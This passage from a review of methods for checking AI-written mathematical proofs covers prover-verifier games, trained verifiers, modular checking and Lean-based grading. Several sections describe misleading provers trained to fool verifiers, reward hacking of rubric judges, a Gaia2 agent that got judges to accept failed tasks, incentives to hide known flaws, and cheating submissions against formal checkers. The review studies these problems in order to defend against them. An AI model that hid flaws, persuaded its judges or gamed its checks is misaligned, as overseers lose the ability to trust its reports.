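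Suppose a prover writes four solutions to a problem, and their scores relative to the average are +2, +1, −1 and −2. The first and third have the right answer. In the main version of the game, the helpful prover's rewards are +2, −1, −1 and −1, while the misleading prover's would be −2, +1, −1 and −1. Any solution with a below-average score earns a reward of −1, even if its answer suits the prover's role, so both provers learn to be convincing.

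New misleading provers needed more training to fool later verifiers than earlier ones, and larger verifiers were also harder to fool. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. Their accuracy on the misleading prover's solutions fell, but the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

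A prover trained only to get right answers solved roughly 80% of problems, compared with roughly 60% for the helpful prover, but its solutions became almost unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by keeping solutions readable a "legibility tax".

### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kim and Lee (February 2026) tried to avoid this loss of accuracy in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by dividing the prover's work between two models. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. A misleading translator receives the true answer and learns to argue for a different one.

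Their definition of checkability has two conditions:

- Completeness: whenever the prover's answer is right, the verifier accepts its solution.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every possible solution with a wrong answer.

In the older definition, completeness also required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee separate the two requirements because a model can give checkable solutions to some problems and fail on others.

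The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. A more convincing rewrite raises its reward if the answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong. The misleading translator is rewarded for convincing solutions with wrong answers. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and both conditions of checkability hold. The proof assumes ideal conditions, so it does not guarantee this result when training real models.

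On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained by a method similar to the older game got 22.3% right. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because Kim and Lee ran both methods on a small 2023 model. They suggest the older method may also have done worse because it left no room to reason before writing the solution. The misleading translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The translations also became shorter and more structured, but no people tested whether they were easier to check.

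Both games count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. Soundness therefore does not protect against an invalid argument for a true conclusion, such as the flawed tree induction. For proofs, the reward has to depend on whether the argument is valid, so someone has to supply that judgement during training.

### DeepSeek's check on reported errors

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade full proofs without a reference solution. It lists the errors in a proof and gives a mark of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor faults, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Experts marked an initial set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its mark and theirs.

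The verifier can earn this reward even if the error it reports doesn't exist. Suppose it gives the flawed tree induction a 0 and reports an error in the case n = 1. That case is correct, but 0 is the right score, so the verifier gets the full reward. A proof generator that used this feedback would repair the wrong step.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the mark. They trained it on experts' ratings of some of the verifier's reports. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for its mark by the second model's rating of its report, so the verifier received little reward for an accurate mark with invented reasons. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the marks. But these ratings came from the second model, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so expert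 ratings of new reports would be better evidence.

The researchers next used the verifier to train a proof generator. The generator tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so they had it mark each proof and based 24% of the reward on this self-assessment. If its written assessment gets the top rating, the rewards are:

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Generator's own mark | Reward |
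|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator gets more reward for hiding a flaw it has found in its solution than for admitting it if the verifier misses the flaw, and less if the verifier detects it. Hiding the flaw would therefore bring a higher average reward whenever the verifier is more likely than not to miss it.

As the generator improved, the verifier needed harder examples. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues labelled these automatically. The verifier evaluated each proof many times, and a second model checked the errors it reported. If no evaluation produced an error that survived this check, the proof was labelled correct. More evaluations catch more errors, but if the verifier misses a proof's flaws every time, the proof is labelled correct and used to train the verifier. The researchers report that the labels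 agreed well with expert judgements.

The finished system starts with 64 proofs, checks each one 64 times and revises the best until one passes every check or the system has completed 16 rounds of revision. Experts gave its final proofs full marks on five of the six 2025 IMO problems and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. For every problem it fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks. On the others, the generator usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs, which one would not expect from a model that had learned only to persuade.

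### ProofVerifier across error types and styles

A verifier trained on a narrow range of proofs may learn to recognise their style. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the verifier in *ProofVerifier* on 20,904 examples. These included official solutions, students' work, proofs by several models, and official solutions that models had paraphrased or had completed after the researchers removed key steps.

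For most of the AI-written proofs, three models made five judgements in total, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. They rejected 12 of the 30 combinations, and agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average in the other 18. Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable but excludes wrong proofs that the judges disagree about, which may be the most useful for training.

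The test set had 238 proofs, of which people had marked 141 right and 97 wrong. Training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.8% for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the largest, with 32 billion. The smallest model's results on the wrong proofs were:

| Error in the proof | Share of wrong proofs | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
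| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Gap in the logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Together, these figures mean that the model still accepted 43% of the wrong proofs after training, down from 56% before. Its overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of right proofs both times, so training made it better at telling right proofs from wrong ones, not just stricter.

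Training helped less when the proofs were written in a different style. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite the test proofs while keeping their logical structure. The smallest model's accuracy was 68.5% on proofs written like textbooks, 67.5% on those written like research articles and 58.2% on those written like forum posts, only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points above the untrained model. Accepting every proof would have scored 59% on the original set, so the model was of little use on the forum style. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, since a terse version can leave out a step that the original proved.

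Yang and colleagues also found that a verifier could collapse during training because a muddled assessment earned the full reward if it happened to end in the right verdict. They used another model to withhold the reward from repetitive or incoherent assessments. Unlike DeepSeek's second model, this one did not check the mathematics, so a fluent assessment that invented an error could still earn the reward.

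On proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, the smallest model scored 75.7%, while a verifier of the same size trained on that corpus scored 82.0%. On Yang and colleagues' own test set, the smallest model scored 76.8% and the other verifier 64.6%. Each verifier did better on proofs like those it had seen in training. None of the tests used proofs from a model trained to fool ProofVerifier, so they measure its accuracy on varied proofs but not its resistance to deliberate persuasion.

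### A prover that defends a wrong answer

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) tested deliberate persuasion using multiple-choice science questions rather than proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could challenge its arguments before deciding. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%) under one set of instructions and 18 (9.1%) under another, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

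When Sonnet answered the same questions normally, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong first answers, or 14.9%, without any change. Sonnet's honest mistakes were probably on the harder questions, which Haiku was also less able to judge. On another set of very hard questions, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. The low rates in the deception test are therefore weak evidence of how a verifier would do on questions it can't answer itself. Zhang and colleagues also point out that two sets of instructions don't represent every strategy a prover might learn.

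### Do provers learn mathematics or persuasion?

Training against a judge can teach a model both to write more correct proofs and to get more of its wrong ones accepted. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 proofs are right before training, and the judge accepts 19 of these and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. After training, 40 are right, and the judge accepts 38 of these and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The model now writes twice as many right proofs, but the share of its wrong proofs that pass has tripled, from 10% to 30%. The judge's overall pass rate rises from 27% to 56%, and someone who saw only that rise couldn't tell how much of it came from each effect.

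*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the training judge's verdicts on medical and science tasks with those of a more reliable panel. The model's answers improved, but it also earned more and more credit that the panel would not have given. This effect was clearest when the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76–82% of verdicts. Using GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent trained on a judge's verdicts learned to get the judge to accept failed tasks, until the developers added a check on the style of the agent's output.

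In mathematics, the best evidence that models learn to persuade a judge comes from Kirchner and colleagues. In one test, they rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, this could reduce the prover's accuracy to below 20%, and only the later verifiers withstood it. DeepSeek and NVIDIA also trained their generators on a judge's marks without checking the proofs independently, but experts found many of the resulting proofs complete. Most of the difference is probably because their judges were much stronger relative to the generators.

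The experts' independence varies. Official IMO graders marked Nemotron's proofs, while DeepSeek relied on experts it had chosen. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that, for the 2025 IMO, former medallists marked the proofs by OpenAI's experimental model, while Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had official certification. Both scored 35 out of 42. Such results show that these systems learned more than how to sound convincing, but they cover only the few proofs left after a long selection process and don't show whether the systems' wrong proofs became more deceptive.

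Nemotron offers two small pieces of evidence on that point. Its judges overestimated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which shows that a judge's high marks can overstate a proof's quality. But when the developers let the search on Problem 6 continue after the contest, it found a proof that the judges preferred to the submitted one. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points, while the submitted proof had received 1. The mathematicians did not have the official marking scheme, so the two marks are not strictly comparable, but the proof the judges preferred does seem to be better.

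Developers can also follow a model's progress on separate tests during training. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model on an AI grader's marks, did this with two sets of proof problems. If an automated judge also marks the separate tests, any errors it shares with the training judge will stay hidden. A better test would have experts mark random samples of proofs from before and after training, on the same problems and without knowing which were which. If, after training, the judge accepts a larger share of the proofs that the experts consider wrong, the model has become more persuasive, even if it also solves more problems.

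## Checking a proof in separate pieces

Most automated judges read a whole solution before giving a verdict, so a confident and well-organised argument can make them miss its weak point. The risk grows with length. In a long proof, page 2 may establish a fact under certain conditions, and page 9 may use it without them. Each passage looks fine on its own, so to find the error, a judge has to recall exactly what page 2 proved while following a new argument whose conclusion may well be true. Language models also tend to perform worse as their input gets longer, an effect called context rot.

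Barkallah and colleagues give an example from an AI solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. The solution proves that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} contains no such pair but has elements of both signs. A judge that sees little besides the lemma and the earlier result is more likely to notice the mistake.

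### The tree induction in four pieces

To check a proof this way, one splits it into claims and writes out what each claim assumes. The judge then checks one piece at a time. It may take the conclusions of earlier pieces as given, but must confirm that their premises hold wherever the proof uses them. The flawed tree induction splits into four pieces:

| Piece | Premises | Conclusion | Proof | Check |
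|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T is a tree with one vertex | T has no edges | An edge would need a second vertex | Passes |
| B | Every tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges. T comes from such a tree by attaching a new vertex with one edge | T is a tree with n + 1 vertices and n edges | Attaching the vertex adds one edge to n − 1 | Passes |
| C | Every tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges. T is any tree on n + 1 vertices | T has n edges | Apply B | Fails |
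| D | T is any tree | T has one edge fewer than it has vertices | Induction, using A and C | Passes if A and C hold |

Piece C fails because B requires T to come from a smaller tree, and C doesn't include that condition. The judge can find the missing premise just by comparing the premises of B with those of C, even with no prior reason to suspect that leaves matter.

This works only if the pieces are worded precisely. Suppose C concluded only that "the claim holds for n + 1". A judge could take the claim to be about trees built by attachment when checking C, then about all trees when checking D, and pass both.

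### How Pseudo-Formalization works

Barkallah and colleagues automated this procedure. Their method, Pseudo-Formalization, borrows the explicit premises and separate parts of a computer-checkable proof but keeps everything in ordinary mathematical language. It has six steps, all carried out by an off-the-shelf language model:

1. Translate the proof into modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. The model must not repair or strengthen anything. A separate prompt compares the modules with the original and sends unfaithful ones back for another attempt.
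2. Record which modules use the conclusions of which others. This dependency graph can't contain a loop, because a claim would then help to prove itself.
3. Record inherited assumptions. A lemma inside a proposition takes over the proposition's setting, so a phrase such as "let G be a finite graph" need appear only once. Each module has at most one parent, which prevents it from inheriting two conflicting settings.
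4. Check each module separately. The judge sees the module, its inherited premises and the statements of the results it uses, but not their proofs. In the olympiad tests, it also classifies any fault as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or a small error that is easy to repair.
5. Calibrate the complaints. The model compares them with the original proof, discards those that the translation caused, and decides which of the rest are serious enough to report.
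6. Repeat the procedure and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

The researchers also prove a bound on how much text each check involves. If the premises, conclusion and proof of every module have length at most L, and settings are nested at most D deep, the text needed for one check grows no faster than L(L + D + 1). This bound does not depend on the number of modules, so a longer proof needs more checks but not longer ones. It does not guarantee that the judge gets each check right.

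### Finding errors in Hard2Verify

To test such methods, researchers need proofs in which experts have located the errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Expert annotators marked each of the 1,860 steps right or wrong. The first marking of a proof took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators found 780 wrong steps, and the published rates imply that only 42 of the proofs were entirely correct.

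GPT-5, the best judge tested in 2025, rejected 94% of the wrong proofs when it marked every step. But when asked directly for the first wrong step, it found it in only 63% of those proofs. Weak judges passed almost everything, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged just 10% of the wrong steps.

Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, for both Pseudo-Formalization and an ordinary whole-proof judge that marked all the steps in one reading. After eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the known errors (their recall). Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof, so its precision, the share of reported errors that match known ones, was higher.

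This advantage applies to locating errors. When the task was only to decide whether a proof contained any error, Pseudo-Formalization had much higher recall but not consistently better precision.

*Hard2Verify* also counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, even when the step's own reasoning is sound. The 780 wrong steps therefore come from fewer separate mistakes, and a judge can find many of them by spotting one early error and tracing which later steps rely on it. In Pseudo-Formalization, each module check assumes that earlier results are correct, so this tracing is left to the calibration step.

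### Research papers and First Proof solutions

Barkallah and colleagues made two test sets for research mathematics. One, ArxivMathGradingBench, contains 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed in revision notes. In one note, the author writes that the proof of Lemma 5 is incorrect and that they don't know whether the main result is true. The judge reads the uncorrected version of each paper and has to name the faulty result.

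Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors with either Pseudo-Formalization or whole-proof judging, though Pseudo-Formalization found more of them and raised fewer false alarms. It also did better with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers. Both methods are probably more precise than measured, because a real error that the authors never disclosed counts as a false alarm. Measured recall may be too high, since a judge gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection is mistaken.

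The smaller set, FirstProofGradingBench, avoids the second problem by using the reports of First Proof's expert referees, which explain what is wrong. It has 16 solutions with 24 errors in total. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search and had to compare every cited theorem with its source and look for counterexamples. In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization had 66% recall and 77% precision, compared with 54% and 76% for the whole-proof judge. The difference in recall is about three errors.

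GPT-5.5 also decided which reported errors matched the referees'. When the researchers checked eight matches credited to Pseudo-Formalization, they disagreed with two. The whole-proof judge may have benefited from similar mistakes, but the gap was three errors, so a few wrong matches could change the result.

The 16 solutions are also unusually clear-cut. Barkallah and colleagues left out one of the four systems because its solutions contained so many errors. From the other three, they kept only solutions that the referees agreed needed major work or agreed were essentially flawless. If the omitted system was Momus, which failed on nine of its ten problems, the counts suggest that the set includes all 13 failures by the other three systems but only 3 of their 16 passes. At least one referee had asked for minor revisions to each of the 13 missing passes. Judges of such proofs have to distinguish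 a small, repairable error from a decisive flaw, and this test can't measure how well either method does that. Three correct proofs are also too few to estimate how often a method rejects good work.

### Which stages help

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers changed or removed individual stages and repeated the *Hard2Verify* test:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| No check that the translation is faithful | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
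| Translate, then judge the rewritten proof in one reading | Better than judging the original in one reading, but worse than the full method |
| Pass on every complaint without calibration | Worse than judging the original in one reading |
| Check each original step separately, with the whole proof in view | Higher precision but much lower recall |
| Check each original step with only the problem in view | Worst of all |

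Cutting the proof into steps was not enough on its own, because a stepwise judge that could still see the whole proof needed six runs, or about 56 model calls, to match the recall of the ordinary judge after one call. Rewriting the proof with explicit premises helped even when the judge then read the rewritten proof all at once.

Calibration mattered most, probably for two reasons. Without it, faults introduced by the translation counted against the original proof. Later steps that inherited an error also went unmarked, because each module check assumes that earlier results are correct.

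### What repeated runs add

The last step of Pseudo-Formalization uses pessimistic aggregation, which rejects a proof if any reading reports an error. This rule suits errors that a judge finds only occasionally. Suppose each reading independently has a 20% chance of catching a certain flaw. With five readings, a majority vote catches the flaw only 6% of the time, while pessimistic aggregation catches it 67% of the time.

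False alarms build up in the same way. If one run has a 60% chance of catching a flaw and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a correct proof, eight independent runs give

- chance of catching the flaw: 1 − 0.4⁸, or over 99.9%
- chance of rejecting a correct proof: 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

Results in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) show that runs of the same model are far from independent. On 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a single reading by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs and had a balanced F1 of 0.78, which implies that it rejected about 68% of the wrong ones. If twelve readings were independent and all had to accept a proof, they would have caught virtually every wrong proof but accepted only 0.923¹², or 38%, of the correct ones. Balanced F1 would have fallen to about 0.55. Instead it rose to 0.87,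 which is possible only if the twelve readings together accepted at least 77% of the correct proofs. The readings must often have wrongly rejected the same proofs, so repetition lost fewer correct proofs than it would have if the readings were independent.

Runs also miss the same flaws. Suppose no run can detect 30% of the flaws, and each run catches any of the others with probability 6/7. Each run still catches 60% of all flaws on average, but eight runs together catch just 70%, instead of the 99.9% they would catch if their misses were independent. The First Proof test showed a similar pattern. Extra runs left the whole-proof judge's recall almost unchanged and raised that of Pseudo-Formalization only from 66% to 71%. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns of an extreme case where the prover and the verifier both accept the same false lemma and no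 amount of checking exposes it.

Huang and colleagues found that looking more closely was better value than looking again. Their progressive method reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks:

| Judge | Method | Balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One reading | 0.78 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve readings | 0.87 | $0.071 |
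| GPT-5-mini | Progressive | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One reading | 0.52 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve readings | 0.77 | $0.018 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive | 0.79 | $0.005 |

On the full set of 1,000 solutions, the progressive method raised GPT-5-mini's rejection rate for wrong proofs from about 66% to 82%, but lowered its acceptance rate for correct proofs from 92% to 85%.

Part of that fall may reflect errors that the experts missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected and the experts had marked as perfect. They concluded that the judge had found a critical error in 10 and a minor one in 6, and had misunderstood the other 4. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found 18 of 20 rejections groundless. The researchers were assessing their own method, so independent reviewers might be less favourable. But if even some of the critical errors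 are real, the benchmark understates how well strong judges do.

### Theoria's test on altered solutions

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, split a solution according to what changes from one line to the next. A model rewrites the solution as a sequence of states, each listing what the argument has established and what it still has to find. Every move to a new state needs a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem to justify it. The judge checks whether the justification covers every change, not just whether the new state is true.

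In the tree proof, one state might contain "T is a tree on n + 1 vertices" and the next "T comes from a tree on n vertices by attaching a vertex". The new statement is true, but the judge should reject the move because the problem doesn't state it, no computation produces it, and the proof cites nothing for it.

Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that this format would help with hidden premises and invented citations, because it puts both in plain view. They expected no such benefit for arithmetic errors, which are visible in ordinary text too, or for misapplied theorems, where the judge must understand the theorem in either format. To test this, they used 95 machine-generated solutions in 15 fields, from algebra to economics, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 judged every solution both through *Theoria*'s separate steps and as a whole:

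| Planted error | Solutions | Caught by *Theoria* | Caught by whole-solution judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The pattern fits the prediction, although a difference of two invented citations could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the advantage comes from hidden premises, the category that includes the gap in the tree induction.

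*Theoria* alone caught 12 of the solutions, and the whole-solution judge alone caught one. If the methods were equally good, each of these 13 cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of at least 12 favoring *Theoria* would be (13 + 1)/2¹³, or about 0.0017. Saldivar and Slivinski report this p-value without saying that it is one-sided. Including equally lopsided results in the judge's favor gives 0.0034, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

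Like other results on planted errors, this one has to be read alongside the number of correct solutions that *Theoria* rejected. In an earlier, smaller test, *Theoria* rejected none of the six correct solutions. But a grader that wrongly rejects 39% of correct solutions would still reject none out of six about one time in twenty. The larger test included 15 correct solutions, but Saldivar and Slivinski give no results for them.

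The complete system, which also tries to repair rejected solutions, was much stricter on ordinary questions. On 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, it declined to certify 58 of the solver's 155 right answers, or 37%. On 65 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, it declined to certify 26 of 59, or 44%, because it could not express the reasoning in steps that its judges would accept. Some of those right answers may have rested on bad reasoning, so these percentages may overstate the rate of false rejection, but they show how much usable work such a system can discard.

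On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, this strictness barely improved accuracy. *Theoria* accepted 105 answers, of which 96 were right. A Claude Opus judge that read each solution whole, and could abstain, accepted 148, of which 134 were right. But the two methods made mostly different mistakes. When the Opus judge was limited to its 105 most confident acceptances, at least one method accepted a wrong answer on 14 questions, and both did on only 2, so whole-solution judging may be a useful second opinion.

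### When the translation changes the proof

A translation can hide a flaw by repairing it. A model rewriting the tree induction might add the true statement "since T has a leaf" to piece C, even though the student never wrote it, and the judge would then check a better proof than the one submitted.

Barkallah and colleagues instruct the translator to leave gaps as they are. In the First Proof version, if the original asserts a step without a reason, the module's proof must also assert it without a reason or consist of the word "None". But if the translation still fails the faithfulness check after the last permitted attempt (the third on *Hard2Verify*), the procedure continues with it anyway.

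A distorted translation can also create errors that the original doesn't contain. Calibration can remove these. On the First Proof solutions, the calibrator could dismiss a complaint only by quoting the passage in the original that supplied the missing reasoning. A silent repair is harder to undo, because it leaves no complaint to examine. The calibrator on *Hard2Verify*, unlike the one for First Proof, could report errors that the module checks had missed.

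### Omissions between the pieces

Every piece can be correct while the proof as a whole fails. Suppose the translator narrows piece C to trees built by attachment. C is now valid, but D needs the result for all trees, so the flaw moves to D. A judge checking D will find it only by carefully comparing the statement C proves with the one D needs.

A missing case is harder still, because it may not belong to any piece. *Hard2Verify* notes in its annotator guidelines that when a proof as a whole overlooks a case, there is no step to mark as wrong. For First Proof, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added to both methods a separate check of whether the submission proves the original problem or only a weaker or conditional version.

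*FaithSieve* (2026) records the current assumptions and remaining goal at each point of a proof. If a proof treats even and odd m as separate cases, each case becomes a branch with its own goal, so a forgotten case should appear as a goal without a proof. This works only if the model that builds the branches includes the one the writer forgot.

A word can also change meaning gradually, so that each step looks acceptable next to its neighbours. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that *Theoria* can miss this, and that an initial misreading, such as "at least" for "at most", can pass the check of the starting state. They did not test *Theoria* against a prover trained to fool its judges.

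### The cost of checking the pieces

Eight runs of Pseudo-Formalization on the *Hard2Verify* proofs cost $264, compared with $30 for eight whole-proof readings. For the 100 research papers, the costs were $772 and $76. A single run on a competition proof therefore costs about as much as nine whole-proof readings. Just over half of the *Hard2Verify* cost came from translating the proofs and checking the translations, before the judge examined any of the mathematics.

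For First Proof, the researchers saved money by translating each solution once and repeating only the later checks. But every run starts from the same translation, so if a flaw was corrected in translation without being noted, repeating the checks can't reveal it.

Eight runs of Pseudo-Formalization cost about $1.32 on a competition proof or $7.72 on a paper, which is cheap compared with the hour and a half that an annotator spent on each *Hard2Verify* proof. The cost matters more in training, where a judge may have to mark millions of attempts. Huang and colleagues' progressive method is better suited to training because it needs no translation and examines the smaller pieces only if the proof passes the first reading.

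## Formal proof checkers as graders

A formal proof checker replaces the language model as the final grader. In Lean, the theorem and its proof are written as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules of logic, the permitted axioms and results it has already checked. People and AI systems usually write these proofs with tactics, which are commands that fill in routine steps automatically. A tactic may contain a bug, but the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produces.

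FormalRewardBench asks for comments that defend a faulty step. These might sway a language model, but they have no effect on Lean's kernel because Lean skips comments. The kernel is also stricter than a human referee, because it rejects a proof that leaves out a detail every mathematician could supply.

### The missing leaf in Lean

Suppose someone writes the flawed tree induction in Lean. After the base case, Lean lists what the writer may use and what is left to prove:

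- Known: every tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges.
- Known: T is a tree on n + 1 vertices.
- To prove: T has n edges.

The student next attaches a vertex to a tree on n vertices, producing a tree U. Lean will accept a proof that U has n edges, but the goal is about T, and nothing on the list connects T with U. To finish, the student has to prove that T can also be built by attaching a vertex to a smaller tree, which requires T to have a leaf. A student writing ordinary prose can switch from U to T without noticing the gap, but in Lean the missing lemma remains on the list as an unproved goal.

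The writer could cover the gap with "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean process the rest of the file with a warning. Lean records "sorry" as an extra axiom, so checking which axioms the proof uses exposes it. The writer could also restrict the theorem to trees built by attaching vertices. The kernel would rightly accept that proof, but the theorem is weaker than the one in the question.

If the writer proves that T has a leaf, the kernel will accept the full theorem, but the student's written solution still lacks that lemma and deserves 2 out of 7. An AI system might even drop the induction and formalise the argument that pairs vertices with edges. A formal proof can therefore establish that a theorem is true without showing what mark the student's solution should get.

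### Does the statement match the problem?

*From Solvers to Research* stresses that the kernel's acceptance applies only to the exact formal statement, under the definitions and axioms in use. Someone still has to decide whether that statement expresses the original problem. Small slips can change its meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, for example, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If the conditions of a theorem contradict each other, as in a claim about trees that contain a closed loop, the theorem is true whatever it concludes. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that such a mistake causes no visible failure and produces "a theorem that is true and off target".

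Sometimes the original wording of a problem is ambiguous, and the kernel can't determine which meaning was intended. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI system's attempt at Problem 741 from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Part of the problem concerns the density of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the statement is still open under a third.

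Faulty formal statements also tend to be over-represented among those that get proved. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 statements have errors that make them easy to prove, and that an AI system proves all of these but only 3% of the other 980. About 40% of its roughly 49 accepted proofs will be of the wrong theorem. The same selection effect concentrates a judge's grading errors among the proofs it accepts, but here the errors are in the statements to be proved.

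### Submissions that might try to cheat

An AI system rewarded for passing a formal check gains nothing from a convincing style, but it could gain from a weakness in the statement or the checking software. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from September 2026, guards against this. It consists of 68 conjectures, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept a submission only if it passes Comparator, a program maintained by the organisation that develops Lean and built for submitters who may try to cheat. It has four main safeguards:

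| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A trusted copy of the statement, which the submitted theorem must match exactly, along with every definition it uses | Proving something that only resembles the conjecture |
| Isolation of the submission from the program that gives the verdict | Interference with the verdict |
| A short list of permitted axioms | Assuming the result or leaving a gap |
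| Replay of the whole proof through the kernel | Relying on the submitter's own check |

This still requires trusting the kernel, Comparator, the isolation software and the statements themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from an open-source library of formalised conjectures. They produced the other 18 with an AI translation system, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed each one.

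With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two of the 68 problems), and the other four systems scored zero. These scores may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that are missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Such an argument earns no credit on the benchmark, but First Proof's referees could pass it if it were written out as an ordinary proof.

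### When a translator repairs the proof

To grade an ordinary written solution with Lean, one first has to translate it. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, a study from June 2026, tested whether AI translators preserve errors and gaps or silently repair them. The researchers used written proofs from two sets of mostly school and competition problems, miniF2F and MATH-500, and made three kinds of edit:

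- A number edit changes one number. In "from 2x + 3 = 17 we get 2x = 14, so x = 7", the 14 might become 16.
- A symbol edit reverses a relation or operation, such as ≤ to ≥ or + to −.
- A step deletion removes the reason for a claim but keeps the claim.

They made the first two kinds in both statements and proofs, for a total of 2,637 edits. An output is faithful if it carries over the edit and reverted if it restores the original. For a deletion, a faithful output leaves the claim unproved or assumes it, while a reverted one supplies a proof. The faithful rate (FR) and reverted rate (RR) are

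FR = faithful / (faithful + reverted) and RR = reverted / (faithful + reverted),

so they always add up to 100%. Both leave out unclear outputs, such as those that never mention the edited item. If 6 of 100 outputs are faithful, 84 reverted and 10 unclear, FR is 6/90, or 6.7%, and RR is 93.3%.

The faithful rates for edits to proofs were:

| Translator | Number, miniF2F | Number, MATH-500 | Symbol, miniF2F | Symbol, MATH-500 | Deletion, miniF2F | Deletion, MATH-500 |
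|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 8.1% | 42.6% | 59.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 18.5% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 8.5% | 25.0% | 35.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 37.1% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 36.5% |
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 41.4% | 13.6% | 27.7% |
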